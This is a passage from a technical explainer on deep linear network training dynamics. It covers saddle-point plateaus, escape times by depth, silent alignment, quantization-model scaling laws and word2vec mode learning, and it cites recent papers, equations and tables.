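| 2.5 | 2.46 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | about 0 | about 0 |

Depth slows learning, but it can also make a mode rise faster once the rise begins. In a single layer, every mode takes 2.2τ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. In the two-layer network, the mode of strength 1 also takes 2.2τ, and the mode of strength 4 takes a quarter of that time.

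If the inputs are not whitened, a single layer also learns some things before others, because its weights adapt faster along input directions in which the data vary more. But each weight still changes fastest at the start. Learning in a particular order is therefore only weak evidence for the mechanism described here, and a plateau before each rise is stronger evidence.

Saxe and colleagues also extended the two-layer solution to non-white inputs whose main directions of variation coincide with the input directions of the modes. The variance of the data along each direction then changes the final size of the weights, but a mode still starts to grow at a rate set by s.

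### Broad distinctions first

The modes in the copying task were chosen by hand, but in data with categories and subcategories, modes often have a natural meaning. The 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues includes a small example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share a second, and the two plants share a third. Each item also has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary.

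The strongest mode represents what all four items have in common. The next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. With these properties, the strengths are in the ratio 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1. The network therefore learns what the items share, then the difference between animals and plants, and finally the differences within each pair.

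During training, the network temporarily makes an error that nothing in the data supports. Its prediction for whether a salmon can fly starts near 0 and should end at 0. Once the network has learned the first mode, it predicts the average value, 0.25, for all four items. After the second, it treats the canary and the salmon alike, and the prediction rises to 0.5. The prediction returns to 0 only when the network learns the third mode. The total loss falls throughout, because the gains on other properties outweigh this growing error. Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network starting from the same blank state never develops a temporary error of this kind.

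Something similar happens in language models during the induction bump, when predictions of some tokens get worse while the average loss improves. But any model that learns a general rule before its exceptions can make temporary errors of this kind, so they aren't specific evidence of linear dynamics.

### Random starting weights

Real networks start from random weights, which do not lie on the invariant manifold. The formula is still a good guide if those weights are small. At first, every product of weights is negligible, and the equations for a mode reduce to

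τ da_i/dt ≈ s_i b_i
τ db_i/dt ≈ s_i a_i

Adding these two equations shows that the sum a_i + b_i grows exponentially, and subtracting one from the other shows that the difference shrinks at the same rate. The two lists therefore become nearly identical while both are still too small to affect the loss. Competition removes the crosstalk between modes more slowly.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* analyzes very large networks with whitened inputs. One layer starts at zero, and the other starts as a random matrix with orthogonal columns of squared length 2ρ. When ρ is tiny, the network's directions line up with those of the task in a time independent of ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value. The loss begins to fall only after a time proportional to ln(1/ρ).

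With τ = 1 and enough hidden units, the network has learned the modes stronger than 1/(2c) by time c × ln(1/ρ). The half-time formula gives the same threshold if u₀ is proportional to ρ, even though the two layers start far from balanced here. Simulations with 500 inputs approached these limits as ρ decreased.

### The simulations of 2013

Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on a larger hierarchical task with 32 items, each with its own orthogonal input and 1,000 features. They generated the features with a procedure that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) also used in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*. Each feature starts as +1 or −1 at the top of a binary tree and passes down to the 32 items at the bottom, with a 10% chance of changing sign on each branch. Items with a recent common ancestor therefore share most of their features.

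These settings imply that the mode for the first split in the tree is about three times as strong as the modes that separate the closest relatives, so the network should learn the first split in roughly a third of the time.

Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights and tracked seven of the modes. The learned strengths followed S-shaped curves close to the formula. They also compared the half-times with the prediction in 100 runs with different random weights. Learning happened somewhat later than predicted, which they attributed to competition between modes. The experiment is a good test of the fourth and fifth assumptions, because the random weights satisfied neither exactly. It does not test the assumption of whitened inputs, which the task satisfied by design.

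The same experiment included a nonlinear network with tanh units, which squeeze any number into the range between −1 and 1. To compare this network with the theory, Saxe and colleagues computed the correlation between its inputs and outputs during training and measured how strongly each of the task's modes appeared in that correlation. The resulting curves were also close to the formula, though the flattening of the tanh function delayed them somewhat further.

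Two facts make the match less surprising. First, tanh hardly changes inputs near zero (tanh(0.1), for example, is 0.0997), so a network with small weights behaves almost like a linear one during the long wait, which accounts for most of the learning time. Second, the task did not require nonlinearity, because a linear network can assign any output to each of the 32 orthogonal inputs.

Saxe and colleagues wrote that the similarity between the tanh network and the linear one was "likely to be problem dependent", and they warned against expecting their solutions to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear regime.

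## Why does training stall near saddle points, and for how long?

In the copying task with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the loss paused near 10.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Each of these values is the loss at a saddle point. A deep linear network has many saddle points, but training from small weights normally passes close to only a few.

### A landscape without bad minima

In a deep linear network trained with squared error, every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle point. Wendin and Altafini trace this result to Baldi and Hornik, who proved in 1989 that networks with one hidden layer have only global minima, and to Kawaguchi, who extended it to any depth in 2016. The result also holds for other convex, differentiable losses if no hidden layer is a bottleneck.

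The saddle points have a simple description if all the modes have different strengths. At each one, the network implements some modes at full strength and leaves out the rest entirely. The loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes. The copying task therefore has eight possibilities, grouped here by rank, the number of modes that the network implements:

| Modes implemented | Rank | Loss |
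|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 |

The three saddles that training passed near are the best approximations of rank 0, 1 and 2. For example, no rank-1 matrix has a loss below 2.5 on this task.

At each of the other saddles, the network implements a weaker mode but lacks a stronger one. The loss at such a saddle always curves downwards in at least one direction, because the hidden units that carry the weaker mode can turn towards the stronger one. Wendin and Altafini calculate the curvature in this direction as the weaker strength squared minus the stronger strength squared. If the network has only the mode of strength 2 and lacks the mode of strength 4, the curvature is 4 − 16 = −12.

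### Why training lingers

Suppose a two-layer network has learned the mode of strength 4, and the other two modes are still close to zero. The learned mode has no error left, so it no longer contributes to the gradient. Each remaining mode still has an error of almost exactly its strength s, so each of its two weights changes at a rate of s/τ times the other weight. Both weights are close to zero, so both change slowly. Their product ab grows in proportion to e^(2st/τ), which is fast relative to its size but barely changes the loss at first. When the mode of strength 2 has reached 1% of its target, the loss has fallen only from 2.5 to 2.46.

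The length of this plateau depends on both modes, because the missing one was already growing while the network learned the stronger one. If both start at the same tiny size u₀, the time between their half-times is roughly

(τ/2) (1/s₂ − 1/s₁) ln(1/u₀)

where s₁ is the stronger mode and s₂ the weaker. In the copying task, the gaps are 1.7 and 3.3 time units.

### Directions settle before the loss moves

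Random starting weights aren't aligned with the modes of the task, but they become aligned while they are still tiny. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They studied it using the tangent kernel, which measures how much a small gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. With small starting weights and whitened inputs, the kernel takes on its final pattern before the loss falls appreciably, and after that only its scale grows.

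The directions settle faster when the gaps between the strengths are larger. While the weights are tiny, a mode of strength 4 outgrows a mode of strength 2 by a factor of e^(4t) with τ = 1, or about 55 by time 1. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* gives a matching bound. In the limit of small starting weights, the squared error in the k leading directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t), where s_k is the k-th largest strength. If the strengths were 4 and 3.9 instead of 4 and 2, reaching the same precision could take 20 times as long.

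What happens without whitened inputs is less clear. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* suggests that early alignment should survive, because correlations among the inputs have a negligible effect while the weights are tiny. However, Atanasov and colleagues showed that such correlations can weaken silent alignment. These findings are compatible. Early in training, the weights turn towards the modes of C_yx, the input-output correlation matrix. But if the inputs are correlated, the best linear map is C_yx multiplied by the inverse of C_xx, which generally has different modes. The weights therefore have to change direction later, when the loss is already falling.

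Some alignment can appear after a single gradient step, even without tiny weights. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) analysed extremely wide networks with one output. One step gave every layer's features a component aligned with the target. The strength of this component in layer ℓ was proportional to ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, which is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers. When the inputs varied equally in all directions, the new features gave no advantage on unseen data over a well-tuned model with the original features.

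### Escape times with more layers

Now let a mode pass through L layers, with the same weight a in each, so that its learned strength is u = a^L. The gradient for each weight contains the product of the other L − 1 weights:

τ da/dt = a^(L−1) (s − a^L)

By the chain rule, du/dt is L a^(L−1) times da/dt. Writing everything in terms of u gives

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

For L = 1, this is the single-layer equation, which has no plateau. For L = 2, it is the logistic equation. With more layers, the power of u is greater than 1, so a small mode grows more slowly than exponentially at first.

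To find the escape time, let each weight start at a small value ε. As long as a is small, the error is close to s, and

τ da/dt ≈ s a^(L−1)

For two layers, the solution is a = ε e^(st/τ). The weight reaches any fixed size r at time (τ/s) ln(r/ε), so the escape time grows as log(1/ε).

For more than two layers, dividing by a^(L−1) and integrating gives

1/a^(L−2) ≈ 1/ε^(L−2) − (L−2)st/τ

The left side starts out huge and has to fall to a moderate size before the mode affects the loss. This takes a time of about

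τ / ((L−2) s ε^(L−2))

The escape time therefore grows as ε^−(L−2), a power of 1/ε instead of its logarithm. The difference is large even for modest depths. With s = 1 and τ = 1, the half-times are:

| Layers | Starting weight ε for u₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Half-time for u₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Half-time for u₀ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 500 | 15,800 |

The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes about the same time in both networks, 2.2 time units with two layers and 2.0 with three. In the three-layer network, this is only about 2% of the time needed to learn the mode, so the rise looks almost vertical on a loss curve.

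The longer wait reflects a flatter saddle. At the origin of a two-layer network, the loss curves downwards in some directions, which makes the saddle "strict". With L layers, all derivatives up to order L − 1 vanish there, so for three or more layers the curvature is zero in every direction. (Activation functions can change these escape times.)

### What is proved and what is conjectured

These escape times assume that each mode has its own hidden units and equal weights in every layer. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) dropped both assumptions in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They drew the initial weights at random, multiplied them by a factor α, and studied gradient flow as α approached zero.

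They proved a theorem about the first escape, from the saddle at the origin. After a long wait, the network follows the same path as a network with one unit in each hidden layer, apart from a rotation of the hidden units, so it learns one mode first. The wait grows as log(1/α) for two layers and as α^−(L−2) for more, as in the calculation for a single mode. The theorem holds for a broad class of convex losses, provided the strongest mode at the origin is unique.

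For networks of up to three layers, this happens with probability 1. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues proved only that the probability is at least one half, because they couldn't rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. They conjecture that the probability is 1 for deeper networks too.

The rest of the sequence is also a conjecture. Jacot and colleagues expect training to move from the rank-one saddle to one of rank two, and so on until it reaches a minimum. In effect, it would look for a solution with one unit per hidden layer, then with two, and add more only as needed. Two obstacles stand in the way of a proof:

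- Training might approach a later saddle from a direction that doesn't lead out again. At the origin, the random starting weights make this unlikely, but nothing randomises the weights again afterwards. Adding a little noise near each saddle would solve the problem, but gradient flow has none.
- In networks with more than two layers, the later saddles have a different shape from the origin. The loss curves upwards in some directions and is very flat in others, which complicates the analysis.

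In a simulation, a network with four layers and 100 units per hidden layer had to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. Its loss had three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* proves the full sequence for one special case, the two-layer set-up described earlier with whitened inputs and one layer that starts at zero. Here ρ measures the squared size of the other layer's starting weights. As ρ shrinks, the time the network spends near each saddle grows in proportion to ln(1/ρ), but the time it takes to move to the next saddle does not grow.

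### When the steps disappear

A deep linear network doesn't always learn in separate steps. Two modes with equal strengths and equal starting sizes rise together and produce a single drop. If the strengths differ slightly, the drops still overlap. A reasonable criterion for separate steps is that the gap between the half-times exceeds the time the weaker mode takes to rise from 10% to 90%. For two layers, the formulas above turn this into

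s₂/s₁ < 1 − 4.4/ln(1/u₀)

With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, two modes remain separate only if the weaker has less than about 68% of the strength of the stronger. With u₀ = 10⁻⁴⁰, the limit rises to 95%. Smaller starting weights can therefore separate modes that would otherwise merge.

Nearly equal strengths also disturb the alignment between layers. In Wendin and Altafini's simulations of a five-layer network with four modes, the layers came close to alignment when neighbouring strengths were 1.5 apart. When the modes came in pairs with strengths only 0.1 apart, the layers moved towards alignment as the network learned the first mode of a pair, and away from it as the network learned the second. The network still learned all four strengths, but the individual directions within a pair no longer matched from layer to layer.

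A network with a single output has at most one mode, because its input-output correlation matrix has only one row. The loss of a linear network that predicts house prices from a hundred measurements can therefore plateau at the start of training, but it cannot then fall in a series of steps separated by further plateaus.

#### Starting far from a saddle

Large starting weights can remove even the first plateau, whatever the size of the initial output. Suppose a mode in a two-layer network starts with a = 3 and b = 0. Its output is zero, as it is at the saddle, but a² − b² stays at 9 throughout training. Since τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and a² + b² can never fall below 9, the mode starts growing immediately. If all the modes start this way, the weak ones start growing at the same time as the strong ones.

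Wendin and Altafini saw the same contrast in a five-layer network with 198 weights. The network typically learned its modes one by one when training started near the origin, but it learned them all at once and converged orders of magnitude faster when training started far away.

In very wide networks, the effect of the initialization scale depends on w, the number of units in each hidden layer. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of the starting weights to w^(−γ). They proved that as w grows, the starting point gets close to a global minimum and far from any saddle if γ is below 1, and close to a saddle and far from any global minimum if γ is above 1. In their simulations, widening the network made the plateaus disappear when γ was below 1 and lengthened them when γ was above 1. At γ = 1, the plateaus were about equally long with 100 and 1,000 units.

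On one task, the network did worse when it avoided plateaus. It saw 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 and had to fill in the rest. With γ above 1, the error on the missing entries approached zero, but with γ below 1, the network did no better than filling every gap with zero.

#### Unequal starts

Small initial weights alone don't guarantee that the strongest mode is learned first. Wendin and Altafini give an example where the modes evolve independently and the layers are perfectly balanced, but a weaker mode starts larger and is learned before a stronger one.

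A weaker mode can be learned first if its starting weights are large enough, and how large they must be depends heavily on depth. Suppose two modes have strengths 2 and 1, and the stronger one starts at u₀ = 10⁻⁶. In a two-layer network, the weaker mode needs starting weights about 26 times as large to reach half its final strength first. In a three-layer network, weights about twice as large are enough, because the escape time is inversely proportional to the starting weight scale ε.

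Random starting weights normally mix the modes, so the stronger one can come to dominate. The theorem by Jacot and colleagues shows that this happens for the first mode when the weights are small enough and the network has at most three layers. But Wendin and Altafini write that it is unclear whether learning is sequential whenever the modes interact.

#### Too many modes to tell apart

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* also examines the case where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. The number of modes grows with them, and their strengths fill a continuous range. The separate steps then merge, and the network learns the modes steadily from strongest to weakest. At any moment, the remaining loss comes almost entirely from the modes it hasn't learned yet.

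In simulations with 500 inputs, about 450 modes and ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, the loss followed this smooth prediction. Even with such a small ρ, the loss did not form a staircase because separate steps would require neighbouring strengths to differ by about 5%. Across 450 modes, that would make the strongest billions of times stronger than the weakest. In networks with only 24 or 96 inputs, the steps became sharper as ρ decreased.

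Alignment also becomes less precise in large networks. If there is a clear gap in strength below a group of leading modes, their directions still settle exponentially fast. Without a gap, the squared error is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/t, because neighbouring modes on either side of the cut-off are hard to separate. If there are fewer hidden units than modes, the front stops once all the units are in use.

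As in a small network, each mode stays near zero for a time before it grows, and stronger modes grow first. But in the limit of many modes with no large gaps between their strengths, only the delay before the strongest modes grow appears as a plateau in the loss.

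## Can many abrupt steps add up to a smooth loss curve?

A deep linear network has a smooth loss curve if its task has many modes of gradually decreasing strength, as the simulations with about 450 modes showed. So the near absence of plateaus in a language model's loss curve doesn't rule out the analogy. The simplest case to calculate is one where the mode strengths follow a power law, and researchers also fit power laws to the loss of language models.

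### Adding up the steps

Suppose the k-th strongest mode has strength s_k = k^(−a), with a greater than ½ so that the total loss is finite. A two-layer network learns half of a mode by a time of about (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀). Ignoring the logarithm, it learns mode k at a time of order k^a, so by time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) modes. The remaining loss is half the sum of the squared strengths of the others:

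½ Σ j^(−2a) over j > k, which is about k^(1−2a) / (2(2a − 1))

Replacing k by t^(1/a) shows that the loss falls roughly as t^−(2 − 1/a).

Separate steps are visible only if the gap between them is longer than the time each one takes. The gap between modes k and k + 1 is about (τ/2) a k^(a−1) ln(1/u₀), and mode k takes about 2.2τk^a to rise from 10% to 90% of its target. The gap divided by the rise is therefore about

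a ln(1/u₀) / (4.4k)

For a = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 3/k. The exact formula, with τ = 1, gives slightly lower ratios:

| Mode | Half-time | Gap to the next mode | Time from 10% to 90% | Gap divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 0.6 |

After the first two or three modes, the steps overlap. At time 100, eight modes are between 10% and 90% of their targets.

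Summing the exact curves gives a loss of 0.31 at time 10, 0.024 at time 100 and 0.0018 at time 1,000. Each tenfold increase in time cuts the loss about 13-fold, while the power law without the logarithm predicts tenfold. The loss falls faster than this power law predicts because weaker modes start closer to their targets and so have slightly less far to grow.

Smaller starting weights would separate more steps, but the number of separate steps grows very slowly as the weights shrink. To make the hundredth plateau visible, u₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹¹. Depth has a larger effect. In a three-layer network with the same u₀ of one millionth, the gap is longer than the rise for the first 18 modes.

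The values here are illustrative and don't fit a language model, whose loss falls much more slowly than 1/t. In the largest model that Mircea and colleagues measured, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 4%, which gives an exponent of about 0.06. Taken at face value, that exponent would require *a* to be about 0.515. The strongest mode would then account for only about 3% of the initial loss, so even a perfectly abrupt step would be hard to see.

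### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a similar explanation for language models. It conjectures that predicting text requires many discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The frequency with which text requires the k-th quantum falls as k^−(α+1). If every quantum lowers the loss equally on the tokens that need it, the loss of a network with the first n quanta exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to n^(−α). The paper did not derive this explanation from the equations of training.

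With a few more assumptions, this gives scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as resources grow. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−α) for N parameters. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). If modes in the linear calculation weakened at the same rate as quanta become rarer (a = α + 1), the loss would fall faster with time, with an exponent larger in magnitude by 1, because a missing mode adds to the loss in proportion to the square of its strength, while a missing quantum adds in proportion to its frequency.

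Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input specifies one of 500 tasks and contains 100 random bits. The network has to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and each task uses its own three bits. Task frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so some tasks are much more common than others. In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, but the average loss fell smoothly.

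The evidence from language models was weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, which may be true but makes the hypothesis hard to refute. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients, hoping each group would correspond to a quantum. The scaling of the loss implied that group sizes should fall with an exponent of 1.08, and they measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

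Later work has questioned most of the other assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) arrives at the same exponents for model size and data, but its quanta develop gradually and in parallel, much like the overlapping modes above. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that separate laws for parameters and data don't determine what happens when both are limited.

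*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises another criticism, that the model typically treats skills as independent and additive, and that the groups researchers find often don't correspond to interpretable skills. Researchers still use the model, however. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, draws on it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should also scale better.

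In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) add dependencies between skills. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often examples require it. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty and different frequencies. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop in loss on a typical task, and the network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier (rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time).

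When tasks built on one another, frequency alone no longer determined the order in which the network learned them. The network learned the simpler tasks first when they were about as common as the composite ones, but it learned most of the composite tasks first when those were five times as common. Like the dependence of one skill on another in BERT, this effect has no counterpart in the exact solution for deep linear networks.

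### Steps in real text

The most direct evidence for many small steps in language models comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens of held-out text. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, with its own midpoint, height and width. The midpoints varied widely, with many early in training and fewer and fewer later, roughly following a power law.

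The fitted curves should add up to roughly the average loss, since each one was fitted to part of it. A more demanding test kept only the midpoint of each token's drop and replaced the drop itself with the average one. This still reproduced the rate at which the loss fell. In a repeat with models of 19 million parameters, the reconstruction explained between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variation in that rate. The overall curve therefore depends more on when tokens are learned than on how each one is learned.

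Wang and colleagues also changed the distribution of difficulty directly by training a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, all equally common. The model learned short expressions first, and its average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law.

However, an S-shaped curve of adjustable width can also fit a gradual decline. Fitting one locates the largest drop in a noisy record but can't show that the token depended on a single skill. This may be why Wang and colleagues describe one main drop per token, whereas Michaud and colleagues saw improvement at several model sizes.

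### Parity with ready-made skills

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, connect the parity problem to the equations of a deep linear network. Their model computes

f(x) = Σ a_k b_k g_k(x)

The function g_k returns the correct answer, +1 or −1, on inputs from task k and 0 on inputs from other tasks. Every skill is therefore available from the start, and the model only has to learn how strongly to use it. No input belongs to two tasks, so the skills don't interact. Each product a_k b_k follows the S-shaped curve of the exact solution, at a rate proportional to its task's frequency.

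Nam and colleagues derived the same exponents from this model as Michaud and colleagues did for time, data and parameters, and added one for computation, defined as parameters times training time. The loss falls as computation to the power −α/(α+2), provided the model trains just long enough to learn the rarest skill it has enough parameters to learn.

Nam and colleagues then compared the model with an ordinary two-layer network of 1,000 hidden units with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. They used five tasks, each involving three of 32 bits, and set α to 0.6. Unlike the model, the network needed time to discover the skills. To account for this, they trained the network on a single task and found that slowing the model's growth by a factor of 22 made the two match. With that one constant, the model predicted when the network would begin to learn each of the five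 tasks. The fifth task, for example, is 13 times as rare as the first, so it should take 13 times as long.

The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each task because it builds a parity function from several hidden units that grow at different speeds, and the slowest ones lengthen the end of the curve. Similar calibrations for data (800 examples per skill) and width (four hidden units per skill) also predicted the later skills, but the results for width varied more. In repeated runs with ten hidden units, one network learned the fourth task instead of the third, and another failed to learn the second.

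### Does the model skip the hard part?

The difficult part of a parity task is finding the relevant bits, and the model starts with that step already done. A linear network reading the raw bits could not solve the task. The factor of 22 summarises how hard the bits are to find without explaining it. One constant is enough because all five tasks are equally hard, and the model provides no way to calculate how the constant would change if a task depended on four bits. The model's success is therefore limited to the relative timing of equally difficult skills.

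Nam and colleagues reply that a real network may separate the skills by itself. Weights useful for common tasks change much faster than weights useful for rare ones. If the network finishes learning one skill before it starts the next, the skills hardly interact, and a model that treats them as independent is a fair approximation. They present this as speculation, but *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to justify assuming ready-made skills.

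The experiment with five tasks was a favourable case for this reply. If every skill starts at one millionth of its target and α is 0.6, the gap between skills is longer than the rise only for the first five skills. With hundreds of skills, many would be developing at once, so separation in time could no longer keep them from interacting.

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, skills can separate without being supplied in advance. The target is a sum of many terms. Each term applies the same nonlinear function to a different direction of the input, and the p-th term has size p^(−β). A two-layer nonlinear network has to find all the directions from random starting weights.

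It learns the p-th direction abruptly, after a time proportional to p^β, and its loss falls as t^−(2 − 1/β) until its width limits further progress. This is the same law as for the linear network, with β in place of a. Tiny hidden units barely affect one another, and once the network has learned a direction, that direction stops contributing to the gradient. The theorem avoids the problem of overlap by assuming that the inputs have very many dimensions, which makes each rise very short relative to the wait before it. It also assumes that the directions are at right angles to one another and, apart from the size of their terms, equally hard to find, which is unlikely to be true of the skills in a language model.

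### What the shape of the curve leaves open

Nam and colleagues also tried replacing each product a_k b_k with a single weight. Each skill is then learned without a plateau, as in a single-layer network, at a rate proportional to its frequency, but the scaling laws for time, data and parameters stay the same. In both versions, progress on a skill depends only on its frequency multiplied by time, and the power law comes from how the frequencies are distributed.

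A language model's smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against abrupt learning, and its power-law shape is no evidence for it. The exponent reflects how many common and rare skills there are to learn and how much each contributes to the loss, but it doesn't show whether each skill is learned after a plateau or improves steadily from the first step. Both versions even learn the skills in the same order, so only the progress of individual skills can distinguish them.

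## Do models trained on text learn in the order the theory predicts?

A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns stronger modes first. This prediction is narrower than the common observation that networks learn simple things before complex ones, though Simon and colleagues point out that the two closely resemble each other. Almost any theory of learning predicts that easy skills precede hard ones, so testing the linear theory requires measuring the strength of each mode in the data and checking whether training follows that order.

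### Strong modes are not always broad ones

The theory's best-known application is to categories, as in the earlier example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In that example, and whenever items inherit their properties through a family tree, broader distinctions have larger singular values, so the network learns them first. Saxe and colleagues also compared their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned about living things. Its internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The linear network's representations developed similarly.

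But the order depends on the statistics of the data. Suppose the canary and the rose are also small and light, while the salmon and the oak are large and heavy. The singular values become 3.32 for what all four share, 2.24 for small versus large, 1.73 for animals versus plants, and 1 for what remains, so the network learns size before it learns the difference between animals and plants. Saxe and colleagues describe a related case, a tree in which categories at a middle level, such as birds, differ unusually strongly from one another. The distinctions at that level then have larger singular values, so the network learns them sooner.

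If a model learns broad categories first, that supports the linear theory only if those categories also have the strongest modes. Even then, other theories may predict the same order.

### Word vectors that grow one mode at a time

The exact theory connects most closely to real text through word2vec, an older method that represents each word by a vector. Training increases the dot product between the vectors of words that occur near each other and decreases it for words paired at random. Word2vec is a two-layer linear network because it applies no nonlinear function before the loss. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of its training.

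They made four assumptions:

- An approximation that is accurate for small dot products replaces the loss.
- Every pair of words has the same total weight, which stops words such as "the" from dominating.
- The starting weights are tiny.
- Training is gradient flow on the statistics of the whole corpus.

They also gave each word a single vector, whereas word2vec normally uses two. With these changes, the loss for words i and j is a constant plus a multiple of (x − M_ij)², where x is the dot product of their vectors and, for one simple choice of weights,

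M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the frequency with which the two words occur near each other, and P_i P_j is the frequency expected by chance. M_ij is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as expected by chance, about 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice that often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs.

The matrix M takes the place of the input-output correlation matrix. Because M is symmetric, the input and output directions of each mode coincide, apart from a possible minus sign. The model can't learn modes with a minus sign, since the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative. For every other mode that the model has room for, the learned strength u obeys

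du/dt = u(λ − u)

where λ is the mode's strength in M. This is the logistic equation again, and the mode reaches half its target at about (1/λ) ln(λ/u₀). The derivation assumes nothing about the text, because the equal weighting does the job that whitened inputs do in the original solution. The extension to random starting weights is not yet a rigorous proof.

Karkada and colleagues then trained on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. In the approximate model, the singular values rose one after another, close to the predicted curves, even though training used small batches, finite steps and fairly large starting weights. The original word2vec went through a similar sequence, with some mixing between modes.

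The final vectors were similar too. On a standard test of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), word2vec scored 68.0% and the approximate model 65.1%. Vectors computed directly from the 200 strongest modes of M, without training, scored 66.3%. Vectors computed from the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), the obvious alternative to M, scored only 8.4%, even though word2vec would reproduce that matrix exactly if its vectors were long enough.

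This experiment does test singular-value order, because the predicted order and times are calculated from the corpus, not from observations of the model. But the result is for a very simple model. Word2vec learns which words occur near each other, but it does not use their order and has no attention.

The experiment also shows that modes may not match human concepts closely. The three strongest modes correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common Wikipedia topics. One of the next ten or so concerns war, but by the hundredth the modes have no obvious meaning. Grammatical relations such as the one between "went" and "going" depend on a few strong modes and many weak ones. As the model learns more modes, it first represents such a relation more clearly, but later the weak modes may add more noise than signal. An ability can therefore take several steps to develop, even in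 a model that learns one mode at a time.

### From nearby words to the next word

Language models that predict the next word may learn in a different order from word2vec, whose strongest modes are topics. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that recurrent language models learned parts of speech earlier than topics. Both results could fit the theory. Topic strongly affects which words occur near each other, while grammar strongly affects which word comes next, so the two tasks may have different strongest modes. But Saphra and Lopez compared internal representations over time, which doesn't show whether grammar had the stronger modes in their data.

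Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, propose a matrix for next-word prediction with a row for every word and a column for every context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context, however often, and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

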